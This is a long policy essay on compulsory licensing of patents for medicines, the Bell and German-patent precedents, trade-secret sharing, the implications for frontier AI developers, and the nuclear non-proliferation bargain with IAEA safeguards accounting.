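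Supporters of Article 31bis reply that countries seldom needed it. India did not patent medicines until 2005, so its manufacturers could export the older HIV drugs without a licence, at prices Apotex struggled to match. This is a weaker explanation for recent years, because India now patents new drugs as other countries do.

### Four licences and their prices

The Indian prices below come from the Bombay High Court, and the Colombian ones from Make Medicines Affordable's *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026).

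| Licence | Owner's price | Generic price | Fall | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, efavirenz (HIV), 2006 | About 1,400 baht a month | About 650 baht | 54% | 0.5% of sales |
| Brazil, efavirenz (HIV), 2007 | $1.59 a pill | About $0.45 | 72% | 1.5% |
| India, sorafenib (cancer), 2012 | 280,428 rupees a month | 8,800 rupees | 97% | 6%, later 7% |
| Colombia, dolutegravir (HIV), 2024 | 450,000 pesos a month | 15,000 pesos | 97% | 0.11 pesos per milligram |

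The licences achieved somewhat less than the price falls suggest, because a patent owner facing a licence may offer a discount. Merck, which owned the efavirenz patent, offered Brazil $1.10 a pill. The Indian generics that Brazil imported cost 59 percent less than that offer.

Thailand went furthest. After licensing efavirenz, it licensed the HIV drug Kaletra and the heart drug clopidogrel in January 2007, and three cancer drugs a year later. All were government-use licences, and the ministry did not negotiate with the patent owners first.

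**India** is the only one of the four that licensed a private competitor to sell on the open market, so it needed the negotiation step. Sorafenib, which the German company Bayer sells as Nexavar, slows kidney and liver cancer but does not cure them. The generic manufacturer Natco asked Bayer for a licence in December 2010, and Bayer refused within the month. Natco applied to India's Controller of Patents in July 2011, after the three years that Indian law gives a patent owner before anyone can apply for a compulsory licence.

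Indian law allows a licence if the public's reasonable requirements are not being met, if the price is not reasonably affordable, or if nobody is "working" the invention in India. One ground is enough, but the Controller found all three. Bayer pointed to its assistance programme for poorer patients and to sales by Cipla, another generic company, which Bayer was suing for infringement. According to *Bayer Corporation Vs. Union of India and Others* (2020), a case summary from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the appeal board rejected both points because charity is not commercial supply and an owner can't meet its own duty through sales it is trying to stop. The board softened the third ground by accepting that importing a drug can sometimes count as working it.

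The licence also required Natco to manufacture in India and give the drug free to at least 600 needy patients a year, according to BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar*. The High Court upheld the licence in 2014, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. As of UNCTAD's 2020 summary, the Controller had granted no other compulsory licence.

**Colombia** was paying far more for the HIV drug dolutegravir than neighbours covered by the drug's voluntary licence, because the owner, ViiV Healthcare, had left Colombia out. The health ministry declared a public interest in October 2023. The patent authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, granted a compulsory licence in April 2024, and the first generics arrived in February 2025. Colombia bought about 819,000 bottles of a pill that combines dolutegravir with two other HIV drugs. MSF's *Colombia Lenacapavir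 Access Snapshot* (2026) reports that the bottles should cover about 50,000 people through 2026, and that the ministry estimated savings of $73 million. Afidro's *Licencia obligatoria de medicamento para el VIH* (2024), a statement from the drug industry's association, objected that the licence violated intellectual property rules, due process and doctors' autonomy.

### What the owner is paid

Natco owed Bayer a royalty of 6 percent, or 528 rupees on a monthly pack sold at the maximum price of 8,800 rupees. The appeal board raised the rate to 7 percent, or 616 rupees, about $12 at the exchange rate of the time. Bayer took in as much from selling one pack at its own price as from royalties on about 455 of Natco's packs. But Bayer didn't lose the difference on every pack Natco sold, because most of Natco's customers could never have paid Bayer's price.

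UNCTAD describes the royalty as a share of Natco's profits, but the High Court's judgment describes it as a share of net sales. The two could produce very different royalties, because a generic manufacturer can sell a great deal and report very little profit.

*Metodologia calculo de compensacion licencia obligatoria para patente 07115501A* (2024), a study by economists at Colombia's Superintendence, compared four published formulas for calculating compensation under a compulsory licence. Three take a percentage of the generic price. The fourth, the tiered method, takes a percentage of the brand's price in a rich country and adjusts the rate for national income. Dolutegravir cost about $680 a month in the United States and $1.21 as a generic. The economists rejected the tiered method because even 1 percent of the American price would have been more than five times the generic price.

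Colombia set the royalty for dolutegravir using guidelines that the Japan Patent Office published in 1998. The calculation starts with a rate of 2 to 4 percent, depending on how profitable the drug is. Officials can then raise or lower the rate by up to half for factors such as medical value and public need, and reduce it again if the generic is costly to introduce or uses several patents. The result is never above 6 percent. Colombia started at 4 percent because its economists, who had no access to the patent owner's profit forecasts, inferred a high profit from dolutegravir's large share of sales.

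The final royalty was 0.11 pesos per milligram, according to *Notes on April 23, 2024 Decision by Colombia Superintendence* (Schouten, 2024). That is 165 pesos, or about 5 US cents, for 30 tablets of 50 milligrams. If all the bottles held 30 tablets, the patent owners would have earned about $42,000 on the whole purchase. The Superintendence rejected their arguments that a rate starting at 4 percent undervalued the patent and that a fixed sum ignored the market.

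The royalty is the weakest part of the regime from an inventor's point of view. A royalty set as a percentage of the generic's price falls as the generic gets cheaper, regardless of how much the research cost. Basing it on the brand's price instead can make the generic too expensive for the patients the licence is meant to help.

### Threats from both sides

Governments have sometimes obtained cheaper medicines by threatening a compulsory licence without using one. In October 2001, after letters containing anthrax killed people in the United States, the US health secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer cut the government's price from $1.77 to 95 cents a tablet. In the same year Brazil announced that it would license nelfinavir, an HIV drug, and its owner Roche agreed to a further price cut of about 40 percent. In 2008 Thailand held back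 its licence on the leukaemia drug imatinib because Novartis agreed to give the drug free to patients in the public insurance scheme.

The threat of a compulsory licence can also lead to a voluntary one, which gives the country more suppliers and sometimes the patent owner's help. Gilead extended its voluntary licence for the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to Malaysia in August 2017, while the Malaysian government was preparing a compulsory licence. Malaysia issued the compulsory licence anyway. It is hard to know how much the threat contributed in any of these cases, since large buyers also get discounts without making threats. But drug companies had good reason to take the threats seriously because some governments had carried them out, whereas NIH had never granted a march-in petition.

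Patent owners and their governments push back. Abbott, which makes Kaletra, responded to the Thai licence by withdrawing its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of Kaletra that needs no refrigeration. Soon afterwards it offered the drug to Thailand and dozens of other countries for $1,000 a year, less than half of what Thailand had been paying. The United States moved Thailand to its priority watch list of countries with poor intellectual property protection, partly because of the licences, but Thailand kept them.

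In 2016 Colombia was considering a compulsory licence on imatinib when its embassy in Washington reported warnings that the plan could endanger American money for the Colombian peace process. The government backed down, declaring a public interest in the drug but imposing a price cut of about 44 percent instead of a licence. Seven years later it went ahead with a licence on dolutegravir. Some countries have also signed trade agreements with the United States that narrow the grounds for a licence, which leaves them less freedom than Article 31 would give them.

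### New law in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the European Union adopted a regulation on compulsory licensing during crises, which took effect on January 19, 2026. Previously, a company that wanted to make a patented product in several member states needed a separate licence in each. The European Commission can now grant one licence for the whole Union, but only during a crisis the EU has formally declared under one of three existing laws, two on health emergencies and one on disruptions to the internal market.

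The Commission must also find that it can't secure the supply by other means, including a voluntary agreement, within a reasonable time. It publishes a notice, hears the owner and possible licensees, and takes non-binding advice from a body of national representatives. The licence specifies the licensee, a maximum quantity and a payment that takes account of any public funding the invention received. The licensee must mark its products and can't export them. The licence expires automatically when the crisis ends.

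Enforcement falls almost entirely on the licensee, who faces fines of up to €300,000 and daily penalties for breaking the terms. The owner must not undermine the process, but the regulation sets no fine if it does. The owner also doesn't have to disclose any trade secret, even if the licensee can't make the product without it. The regulation excludes defence products and, according to an earlier statement on the Press Club Brussels site, negotiators also left out gas and chips. There is no record yet of a licence granted under the regulation.

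On April 27, 2026, one day before Colombia's licence was due to expire, the Court of Justice of the Andean Community dismissed a challenge by ViiV and its co-owner Shionogi. They had argued that the licence had no clear time limit. The court held that a public-interest licence needs no fixed end date if its duration depends on objective conditions that can be checked. Three cases are still open in Colombian courts, according to Make Medicines Affordable. In March 2026 Colombia also declared a public interest in two hepatitis C treatments, the step before a licence.

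In India, the Kerala High Court held on September 28, 2026 that the central government can use its own power under the Patents Act to have expensive patented drugs made and sold on a non-commercial basis (Jennath, 2026, *Centre Can Invoke S.100 Patents Act To Make Exorbitantly Priced Patented Drugs*). The case concerned breast cancer medicines. The court left it to the government to decide whether to use the power.

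Russian courts have gone further and ordered licences for a domestic company, Biokhimik. In October a Moscow regional court ordered ViiV and Shionogi to license the HIV drug cabotegravir to the company, though the order had not yet taken effect, according to *Russian Court Grants Biokhimik a Licence to Manufacture and Supply Cabotegravir* (2026) by ITPCru, a network of HIV treatment activists. An appeal court has since reportedly reversed a July ruling and granted Biokhimik a licence on dolutegravir too, according to ITPCru's *Russia* (2026).

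### The seven parts

A compulsory licence, like a march-in licence, gives permission to use a patent. The patent owner keeps its manufacturing know-how, which is less of a problem for a simple pill than for a vaccine.

| Part | Compulsory licences for medicines |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any ground in national law, such as an unaffordable price or a public interest; the user must first have asked the owner, except in an emergency or for government use |
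| Beneficiary | A generic manufacturer or the government, for patients mainly in the country that issues the licence |
| Thing transferred | Permission to use the patent |
| Price | "Adequate remuneration", between 0.5 and 7 percent of the generic price in the four cases above |
| Conditions | Limited scope and duration, no exclusivity, mainly domestic supply; exports under Article 31bis need fixed quantities and special labels |
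| Enforcement | National authorities and courts; the owner can challenge the licence and the payment, and its government may apply trade pressure |
| Withdrawal | When the patent expires, or when the circumstances behind the licence end and are unlikely to return, with protection for the licensee's legitimate interests |

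## What a forced licence leaves out, and what it does to invention

A compulsory licence stops a patent owner from blocking a competitor, but it doesn't give the competitor the know-how to make the product. When Brazil licensed the HIV drug efavirenz in May 2007, it first imported pills from Indian manufacturers that already made them. The switch to generics saved the government about $30 million a year, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. *Towards equity in health* describes how Brazil then began making both the active ingredient and the finished drug. The state laboratory Farmanguinhos delivered its first tablets in early 2009, nearly two years after the licence. Efavirenz is a fairly simple compound and Indian firms had already copied it, so two years is probably near the low end for a newcomer.

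### Why a vaccine is harder to copy than a pill

Chemists can analyse a pill like efavirenz and find their own way to make the same compound. With a vaccine, the result depends much more on the manufacturing process. Moderna's and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccines carry genetic instructions, called messenger RNA or mRNA, inside tiny particles of fat. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* (Gurgula and Hull, 2021) describes how manufacturers make them. Bacteria produce the right DNA, enzymes copy it into mRNA, and a machine combines the mRNA with specially made fats. The manufacturer then fills the vials and ships them, in Pfizer's case at very low temperatures. Combining the mRNA with the fats is the hardest step, because it needs a purpose-built device that controls mixing, flow, concentration and temperature very precisely. The companies perfected this step through long trial and error.

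Patents cover parts of such a process. Gurgula and McDonagh (2025) point out in *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* that one product can have dozens of patents, and that each may describe its own invention properly while none explains how to combine them. The companies keep the rest secret. Six of the ten best-selling medicines of 2022 were large-molecule products of this kind, including two COVID vaccines. When governments negotiated TRIPS, most drugs were small molecules with one or a few patents each, and a patent licence was usually enough to copy them.

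Companies gave away little of this knowledge during the pandemic. In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a pool for sharing COVID technology, but it had received no contributions by the time Gurgula and Hull wrote. Johnson & Johnson refused to license its vaccine to Biolyse, the Canadian company that Bolivia hoped to buy from.

### Afrigen's vaccine

In June 2021 the WHO chose Afrigen Biologics, a company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. According to *Ensuring vaccine access through local production*, the South African Medical Research Council coordinated research, the vaccine company Biovac was to be the first manufacturer, and the Medicines Patent Pool, which the WHO backs, handled fundraising and legal matters.

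The WHO wanted the original makers to help. Moderna and Pfizer did not cooperate, so the project turned to reverse engineering, according to *A passion to change the landscape and drive a renaissance*. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID vaccine patents during the pandemic, so Afrigen had roughly what a patent licence would have given it, but it still had to work out the manufacturing process.

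Afrigen had its own candidate vaccine within six months, according to *Our project, your problem?*, a 2024 case study. This suggests that a capable team can manage without the owner's know-how, but Afrigen had unusually good advisers. *From lab to mass production* reports that they included NIH scientists who had done foundational work on mRNA vaccines. NIH was also Moderna's partner on the COVID vaccine. Gurgula and McDonagh think it likely that NIH passed on unpublished knowledge, although the details aren't public. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a team can get know-how elsewhere when the owner won't share it than that a team can do without know-how.

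A candidate vaccine also has to go through trials and approval and be manufactured at factory scale. The 2024 case study still listed precarious funding and the threat of patent lawsuits among the project's risks.

Owners who shared willingly have done much better. In 2020 Oxford University gave the Serum Institute of India a sample and the documents for its vaccine, and the institute had made more than a billion doses by the end of 2021. The Texas scientists who created another vaccine, Corbevax, sought no patents, published their methods and supplied samples. Companies in India and Botswana then began producing it.

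### The WTO's COVID decision

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked WTO members to suspend parts of TRIPS for COVID products, including those that protect patents and undisclosed information. The waiver in their revised proposal of May 2021 would have lasted at least three years. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines only. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland objected that compulsory licences already gave countries enough freedom.

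The decision that ministers adopted in June 2022 is much narrower. It lets developing countries authorise production of COVID vaccines without the patent owner's consent until June 2027. A government can do this by executive order, without negotiating first, and can consider the humanitarian purpose when setting the owner's payment. The manufacturer can export any share of its output, so the domestic-supply rule that made Rwanda's order from Canada so laborious does not apply.

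The decision covers patents on vaccines, their ingredients and the processes for making them, but it doesn't require anyone to hand over trade secrets. It also leaves out tests and treatments, and in early 2024 members gave up trying to add them. Ministers agreed to the decision only after the vaccine shortage it was meant to address had ended.

The original proposal would not have solved the know-how problem either. A waiver stops a company from suing people who use its protected information, but it does not force the company to reveal a process it has kept secret. Gurgula and Hull therefore argue that governments would need a way to compel disclosure with or without a waiver.

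### A compulsory licence for secrets

Gurgula and Hull propose a compulsory licence that covers trade secrets as well as patents. The owner, the manufacturer and the government would be parties to it. The government would choose the manufacturer and guarantee that the manufacturer keeps the secrets. The licence would specify what the owner must hand over, such as formulas, operating procedures and plant designs, and require the owner's staff to provide training where documents aren't enough. Other companies could get licences too, and the manufacturer couldn't transfer its licence. The owner would get a royalty, typically 2 to 4 percent of the generic price. When the emergency ended, the manufacturer would return or destroy the documents, but its duty of confidentiality would continue.

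American competition law has already been used to make companies share know-how. In a case against the drug company Mallinckrodt, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) secured an order to share a hormone drug's patents and trade secrets with another company. Mallinckrodt had to supply complete records, open its manufacturing sites to the recipient and make staff available to answer questions, and the order provided for an independent monitor. In 2007 the FTC required two merging companies, Hospira and Mayne, to help a competitor make five injectable drugs. Gurgula and McDonagh cite a KEI list of 37 American competition cases that required transfers of know-how, ten of them in medical technology. But companies in these cases often had a reason to cooperate because they wanted something from the regulator, such as approval for a merger. A foreign vaccine maker would have much less reason to cooperate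 with an order from a country where it has no staff.

TRIPS bans compulsory licences for trade marks but doesn't expressly ban or allow them for trade secrets, which it protects only against unfair competition. Gurgula and McDonagh argue that a manufacturer acting within the terms of a government order would not be competing unfairly. No WTO panel has tested this argument.

The main practical objection is that leaks are irreversible. If a manufacturer breaks a patent licence, the owner can end the licence and still has its patent, whereas the owner of a leaked trade secret may win damages but has nothing left to license. Owners usually manage this risk by choosing partners they trust, but under a compulsory licence the government chooses for them. The manufacturer's employees may take what they have learned to their next job, and local courts may be slow to stop them. The government's guarantee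 may also be worth little if the government claims immunity from being sued. Gurgula and Hull admit all this and give only a qualified yes on whether their scheme is feasible.

Gurgula and McDonagh are more confident. They argue that companies regularly share secrets under contract and that the law still protects those secrets after the partnership ends. They would require sharing only with manufacturers that can show suitable facilities and good faith, limit the transfer to what the product requires, and restrict later use. This is a fair answer for written information, but Levine and Sarnoff, in *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing*, distinguish recorded data from uncodified know-how and expertise, which are much harder to compel. An engineer ordered to help could answer every question truthfully and still leave out something important because nobody asked about it.

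Critics also warn that owners who fear forced disclosure will share less by choice. According to an article from George Mason University, as summarised by the advocacy site IP Progress, this would reduce the flow of technology from rich countries to poorer ones. The prediction is plausible but untested. Neither the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, nor the EU's new crisis regulation includes a mechanism to compel the transfer of trade secrets.

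### American licences on German patents

Patent owners also object that forced licences discourage invention. Economists have studied two large American episodes of forced licensing, and invention did not collapse in either.

In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. The following year Congress let the government confiscate those patents. German companies dominated synthetic chemistry, and had received 70 percent of American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed the confiscated patents cheaply to American firms, eventually licensing 727 chemical patents to 326 firms.

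Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted nearly 130,000 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields. In 336 of these fields, American firms had received at least one licence. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20 percent more in those fields than in the others. All the fields benefited from the same tariffs and improving universities, so the difference is more likely to come from the licences.

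American firms chose which patents to license, and they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and Voena repeated the analysis using the number of patents firms *could* have licensed in each field, and still found a rise. They also looked at French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, and found no effect.

The gains took eight or nine years to reach their full size, largely because firms needed know-how that the patents left out. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make the gout drug cincophen from a confiscated patent. The German company BASF's patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, left out critical details, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Experience with production seems to have helped a lot. The chemical company Du Pont's patenting rose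 about four times as much for each licence it received as for each licence that went to another firm, though it may have chosen licences in fields where it was already strong.

The effect on the German owners is harder to predict. *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) explains that a forced licence lowers the expected return on research but also exposes the owner to competition, which can push it to invent more. Their 2015 working paper, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found 28 percent more invention in Germany in fields where the Americans had licensed patents. According to a Cato Institute brief on the research, also titled *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, the rise was 91 percent in a comparison of individual firms and was strongest where there had been little competition.

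The owners lost less than the word "confiscated" implies. They lost their patents in the United States but kept their laboratories, their skilled chemists and their patents at home. Their new competitors needed years to learn the work, and German firms soon resumed patenting in the United States. Moser and Voena suggest that a one-off measure in an emergency may do little damage to incentives to invent, but say that a proper answer would need more data.

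### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. They made up 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents and included the work of Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

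Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of early citations. A new patent has to cite the older ones it builds on, so citations are a rough count of follow-on inventions. The two groups drew similar numbers of citations until about 1954, when news of a possible settlement began to spread. The 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies then cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. Most of the rise came from start-ups and individual inventors, who cited them 32 percent more, against about 6 percent for larger and older companies. Citations by General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to use Bell's patents, did not increase. The additional patents were worth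 at most $5.8 billion, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a figure that assumes nobody would have made these inventions without the decree.

The whole gain came from outside telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Competitors could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. The remedy therefore failed in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was meant to open, though it helped many others. The government sued again in 1974, and Bell was broken up in the 1980s.

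Know-how mattered here too. The decree gave American licensees technical information along with the patents. Foreign companies could use the patents for free but got no technical help, and the effect on them was smaller.

Bell itself kept inventing. It built somewhat less on its own patents after the decree, but other companies' additional work more than made up for this. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, though Bell moved its research toward telecommunications, the only business left to it.

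### A threat known in advance

In both episodes, the inventions already existed and their owners had paid for the research when the government acted, so a licence could not discourage that spending. Patent owners object mostly because a company may decide not to fund its next invention if it expects to have to share the result.

Suppose a project costs $1 billion, has an even chance of success and would earn $3 billion if it succeeded. Its expected revenue is $1.5 billion, so it is worth funding. Now suppose investors see an even chance that the government will force the company to share a successful product, which would cut the revenue from it to $1 billion. The project's expected revenue falls to $1 billion, and it only breaks even. A surprise order issued after the product was finished would not affect whether the project went ahead, so a study of surprise orders can't measure how much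 the threat of one discourages investment.

Bell's behaviour is limited evidence of how companies respond when they expect a mandate. Bell had to license patents issued before the decree for free, but it could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. From the first half of 1955, its pending patents moved through the patent office more slowly than comparable ones, which suggests that Bell was delaying them until after the decree. Bell continued its research after 1956, although it knew that it would have to license future patents to anyone who asked. But it had little reason to cut research, because the "reasonable" royalties turned out to be about what it had charged before, and regulators set its prices to allow a return on its investment.

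The closest thing to a test of a known threat is a pricing clause that NIH began using in 1989, after a public outcry over the price of the HIV drug AZT. Companies that worked with NIH scientists or took exclusive licences on their inventions had to accept that the price of a resulting product should be reasonably related to the public investment in it and to the public's health needs. Companies knew about the clause before they signed and could stay away. Harold Varmus, the NIH director who later refused CellPro's petition, dropped it in April 1995, saying it had driven companies away from useful collaborations without any offsetting benefit to the public.

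The number of research agreements between NIH and companies rose after that, partly because NIH soon introduced a simpler kind of agreement for sharing research materials, which added to the total. The rise is therefore weaker evidence against price conditions than their opponents often claim. The clause was also vague, so companies may have been avoiding the uncertainty more than the prices themselves. A company that turned down an agreement with NIH could still do its research elsewhere, so a fall in agreements need not have meant a fall in invention. The episode does show that a condition can put companies off before anyone has enforced it.

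### What this means for frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced AI models spend enormous sums on chips, data centres and training before they know what a model will earn. Many depend on investors who can put their money elsewhere, and no regulator guarantees these developers a return as regulators did for Bell. A standing mandate to share could therefore reduce investment more than the 1956 decree did, but none of these studies provides a way to estimate the difference.

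The effect would depend heavily on what the developer had to share. The German and American companies gave up patents but kept most of their know-how, which protected them for years. A developer that had to hand over its weights would give away the finished product, and a recipient with enough computing power could run it the same day. Paid hosted access would take much less from the developer, which would keep the model and earn something from each use.

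A patent lasts for many years, but competitors may catch up with a leading model within months. A mandate that applied a year after release would probably do the developer little harm, though by then the recipients might be able to download something as good for free.

The Bell case also suggests that free technology does little for a company that can't reach the market. A start-up with a free copy of a leading model would still need chips to run it and customers for its products, and it might have to get both through its large competitors.

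Finally, economists count more follow-on invention as a benefit and less investment as a harm, but both judgements are less clear for a dual-use technology. Some of the follow-on inventions could be weapons, and people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome a rule that slowed investment. The patent studies measure how much people invented after a forced licence, but not whether the inventions did harm.

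## How the nuclear bargain exchanges technology for inspection

A drug licence works best when the medicine reaches everyone who needs it, but governments can't share nuclear technology as freely, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. On top of any payment, they therefore require the recipient to let international inspectors check what it does with its nuclear material for as long as it has any.

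### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted nearly all information about making bombs and nuclear fuel, and withheld it even from Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and other countries were building reactors of their own.

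In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed the opposite approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. He wanted the nuclear powers to give part of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency to use for electricity, medicine and farming. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to allow cooperation, and the United States began supplying research reactors and training foreign scientists. The IAEA followed in 1957. States never gave it the large stockpile Eisenhower described, and inspection became a major part of its work.

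At first, inspectors checked only what a supplier had asked them to check, usually one reactor and its fuel. A country could accept inspection of an imported reactor and build a second, uninspected one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, closed this gap for its members by requiring inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

### The exchange in the treaty

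The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

In Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Article III also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

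Article IV sets out what these countries get in return. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided a state complies with Articles I and II (Article I bars the nuclear powers from passing on weapons). Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

The long dispute over Article IV is mostly about enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, from the 0.7 percent found in nature to the 3 to 5 percent that most power reactors need. Running the same machines for longer raises the share to about 90 percent, which is weapons grade. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb.

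Iran and many other non-nuclear-weapon states argue that the right covers both processes, because Article IV mentions "production" as well as use and requires only that the purpose be peaceful. American officials have often argued that the right depends on a state's good conduct and does not extend to every sensitive technology.

The text gives each side part of what it wants. It does not forbid a state to enrich uranium under inspection. Even the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that strongly opposes helping Saudi Arabia to enrich, accepts that the kingdom may legally do so. But the right to develop a technology does not include a right to buy it from any particular seller, and the phrase "fullest possible" leaves each seller to decide what is possible. No court or agency can order a sale to a country that has been refused centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich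 uranium.

### How inspectors check a state's accounts

Safeguards resemble a bank audit, with uranium and plutonium in place of money.

A new member first declares its nuclear material to the IAEA by sending an inventory and the designs of the buildings that hold it. Inspectors then visit to confirm that each building matches its design, since a hidden pipe or an extra door could defeat all the later safeguards.

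The operator then keeps accounts for each area of the plant, recording every receipt, shipment and loss. About once a year it measures everything it has and compares the result with the books:

*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520. If it finds 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. This gap is almost never exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error could explain.

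Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is unbroken, inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If they lose it, they have to re-establish the inventory by measurement, which is possible only if they can still find the material.

Inspectors compare a plant's records with the nuclear material on site. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. How often they visit depends on a quantity goal and a time goal.

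The IAEA's quantity goal is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). These figures allow for waste in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so a skilled weapons maker could use less than the IAEA's figure.

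The time goal reflects how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors can make it likely that other governments learn of a diversion in time to react, but they can't prevent one.

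### A reactor's plutonium in one year

A large power reactor makes far more than 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. A reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, because only about a third of the heat becomes electricity. If it runs for 330 days a year, it gives off 990,000 megawatt-days of heat. A tonne of modern fuel yields about 50,000 megawatt-days, so the reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Roughly 1 percent of the used fuel is plutonium, which comes to about 200 kilograms, or 25 significant quantities.

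Saudi Arabia plans to begin with two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. By the same arithmetic, they would together make about 70 significant quantities a year.

This plutonium is fairly easy to track while it stays in the fuel. A reactor of this type discharges about 40 assemblies a year, each containing roughly 5 kilograms of plutonium, so a thief or a government would have to take two to get enough for a bomb. The assemblies are heavy and dangerously radioactive, and they sit in a pool under a camera, so inspectors mostly just have to count them.

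Inspection becomes harder when a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, because inspectors must then measure the plutonium instead of counting items. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would contain about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb. If the measurements were off by 1 percent, the error would be 80 kilograms, so inspectors could not reliably detect 8 missing kilograms. Balancing the accounts every month helps, but 1 percent of a month's plutonium is still nearly 7 kilograms.

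In 2003 Japan reported that its pilot plant at Tokai had built up a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium over 25 years, about 3 percent of the total it had handled. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, and no evidence of diversion emerged. But the accounts alone could not have ruled out diversion, so inspectors at such plants depend heavily on cameras, seals and monitors inside the process.

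### Looking for what a state did not declare

Inspections of the facilities a state declares can miss a secret weapons programme. Iraq was a treaty member with inspected facilities, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a secret weapons programme that the routine checks had missed. North Korea's declaration did not match the inspectors' samples. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites there in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

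The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a state can add to its basic safeguards. Routine inspections cover places where a state has nuclear material. The protocol also covers places that support a nuclear programme but hold no such material, such as centrifuge workshops, research laboratories and uranium mines. States must report more about their research and imports. Inspectors can come at short notice, take environmental samples across a wide area, and ask to see undeclared sites when they find inconsistencies.

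The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but 144 states have ratified one, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal. A government that wants to hide something can decline to sign, so the protocol is most useful when sellers of nuclear technology insist on it.

### What the sellers demand

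Suppliers add conditions of their own. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 states, formed after India's 1974 bomb test, which used a reactor and materials supplied for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines list the items that members should export only under safeguards, and since 1992 members have generally required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. In 2011 they agreed to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology only to states that have an Additional Protocol or, until they do, a suitable regional arrangement. The guidelines are not legally binding, so they work only if each government applies them to its own companies.

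The United States writes its conditions into "123 agreements", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them. A country has to sign one before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. The Arms Control Association lists the section's nine conditions. Safeguards must permanently cover whatever the United States supplies, and in a non-nuclear-weapon state they must also cover all other nuclear activities. The buyer can't use the supplies for any military purpose and must guard them properly. It needs American consent to pass them on, and to enrich or reprocess material obtained through the agreement. These rules also apply to material the buyer makes in an American reactor, including the plutonium in used fuel.

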